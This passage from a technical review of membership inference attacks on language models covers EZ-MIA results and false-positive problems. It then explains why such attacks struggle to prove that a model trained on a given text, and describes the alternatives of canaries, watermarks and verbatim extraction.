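| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
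| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

An outsider using the attack needs the target's token probabilities and must know which base model the developer started from, or have a similar one. The base model should not have already trained on the text, because that would leave a smaller difference to detect. Ilić and colleagues stress that the attacker needs no data from the target's source. This is true for computing the score, but not for setting a cut-off at a chosen FPR, for which they use known non-members from the same dataset.

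Fine-tuning on medical notes will probably improve the model's predictions on all medical notes, so a cut-off set on ordinary web text would probably flag many notes it was not trained on. Comparing with the base model cannot correct for this, because the base model has not learned the new subject. EZ-MIA's false alarms were also concentrated in short texts, averaging 94 tokens compared with 363 for all non-members.

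*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) also avoids reference models, by estimating a record's non-member scores from similar records. It was motivated by the cost of retraining large models, but its experiments covered only image classifiers, so it is not yet clear whether the method works on pretrained models.

### Proving that a model trained on a text

Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for using their work without permission, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a membership attack cannot prove such use. An accuser has to show that the attack has a low false positive rate, which requires models trained without the text. With a commercial model, the accuser does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford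 to repeat the training even with that knowledge.

Testing the attack on other texts does not show how often it wrongly flags a particular text. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every other non-member has a loss of 1 on all models. An accuser who flags losses below 0.5 will wrongly flag the article for half of the models trained without it, but the false positive rate measured on the other non-members will be zero.

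Comparison texts written after the model's training are also a problem, because they differ from the texts under test in date and subject. Taking the texts under test from just before the cut-off date and the comparison texts from just after it reduces the difference, but the developer may have collected their source a year earlier. Then all the texts under test are non-members, even if the model trained on older ones from the same source.

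An author could instead compare a published work with unpublished drafts, but publication also leads other websites to discuss the work. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him.

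Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, considered how an auditor might present an attack to a judge. They found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a real member. The accused developer can point to these errors, even if the model did train on something similar.

The argument is weaker for open models. An outsider can repeat OLMo's final training stage without a given text, and Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained this way works nearly as well as the ideal one. But to claim a very low FPR, an accuser would also need to know how much the loss on that text varies between training runs, which can't be estimated from one reference model.

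Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, two of which the owner has to prepare before publication. The simplest is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a web page, such as a nine-digit number. Later, the owner measures the model's loss on every possible number, or on a large random sample, and checks where the real one ranks. If the owner calls the result proof only when the real number is among the k lowest losses, then

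FPR ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

An owner can test whether a model trained on a page by adding a canary, such as a random number, before publishing the page, then ranking the canary's loss against the losses of all the other numbers the owner could have picked. If the model never saw the number, the chance that it ranks among the k lowest is at most k divided by the number of possible numbers. With a billion possible numbers, a rank in the lowest 1,000 means an FPR of at most one in a million. The owner does not need to know anything about the training data or train any models. The number must not influence the rest of the web, so a meaningless string works better than a character's name. Canaries cannot help with work already published without one, and a model that saw the page only once may not have learned the number.

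The second kind is a watermark. The owner uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then writes or edits the text to favour words from one of them. If the model's output later favours the same list far more than chance would allow, the model probably trained on the watermarked text. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this was detectable when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, but one publisher is likely to contribute far less than that to a model's pretraining data.

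The third is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which would almost never happen by chance. This works on texts that are already public, but probably for few members. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the members that LiRA had identified most confidently. For the easiest of them, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens.
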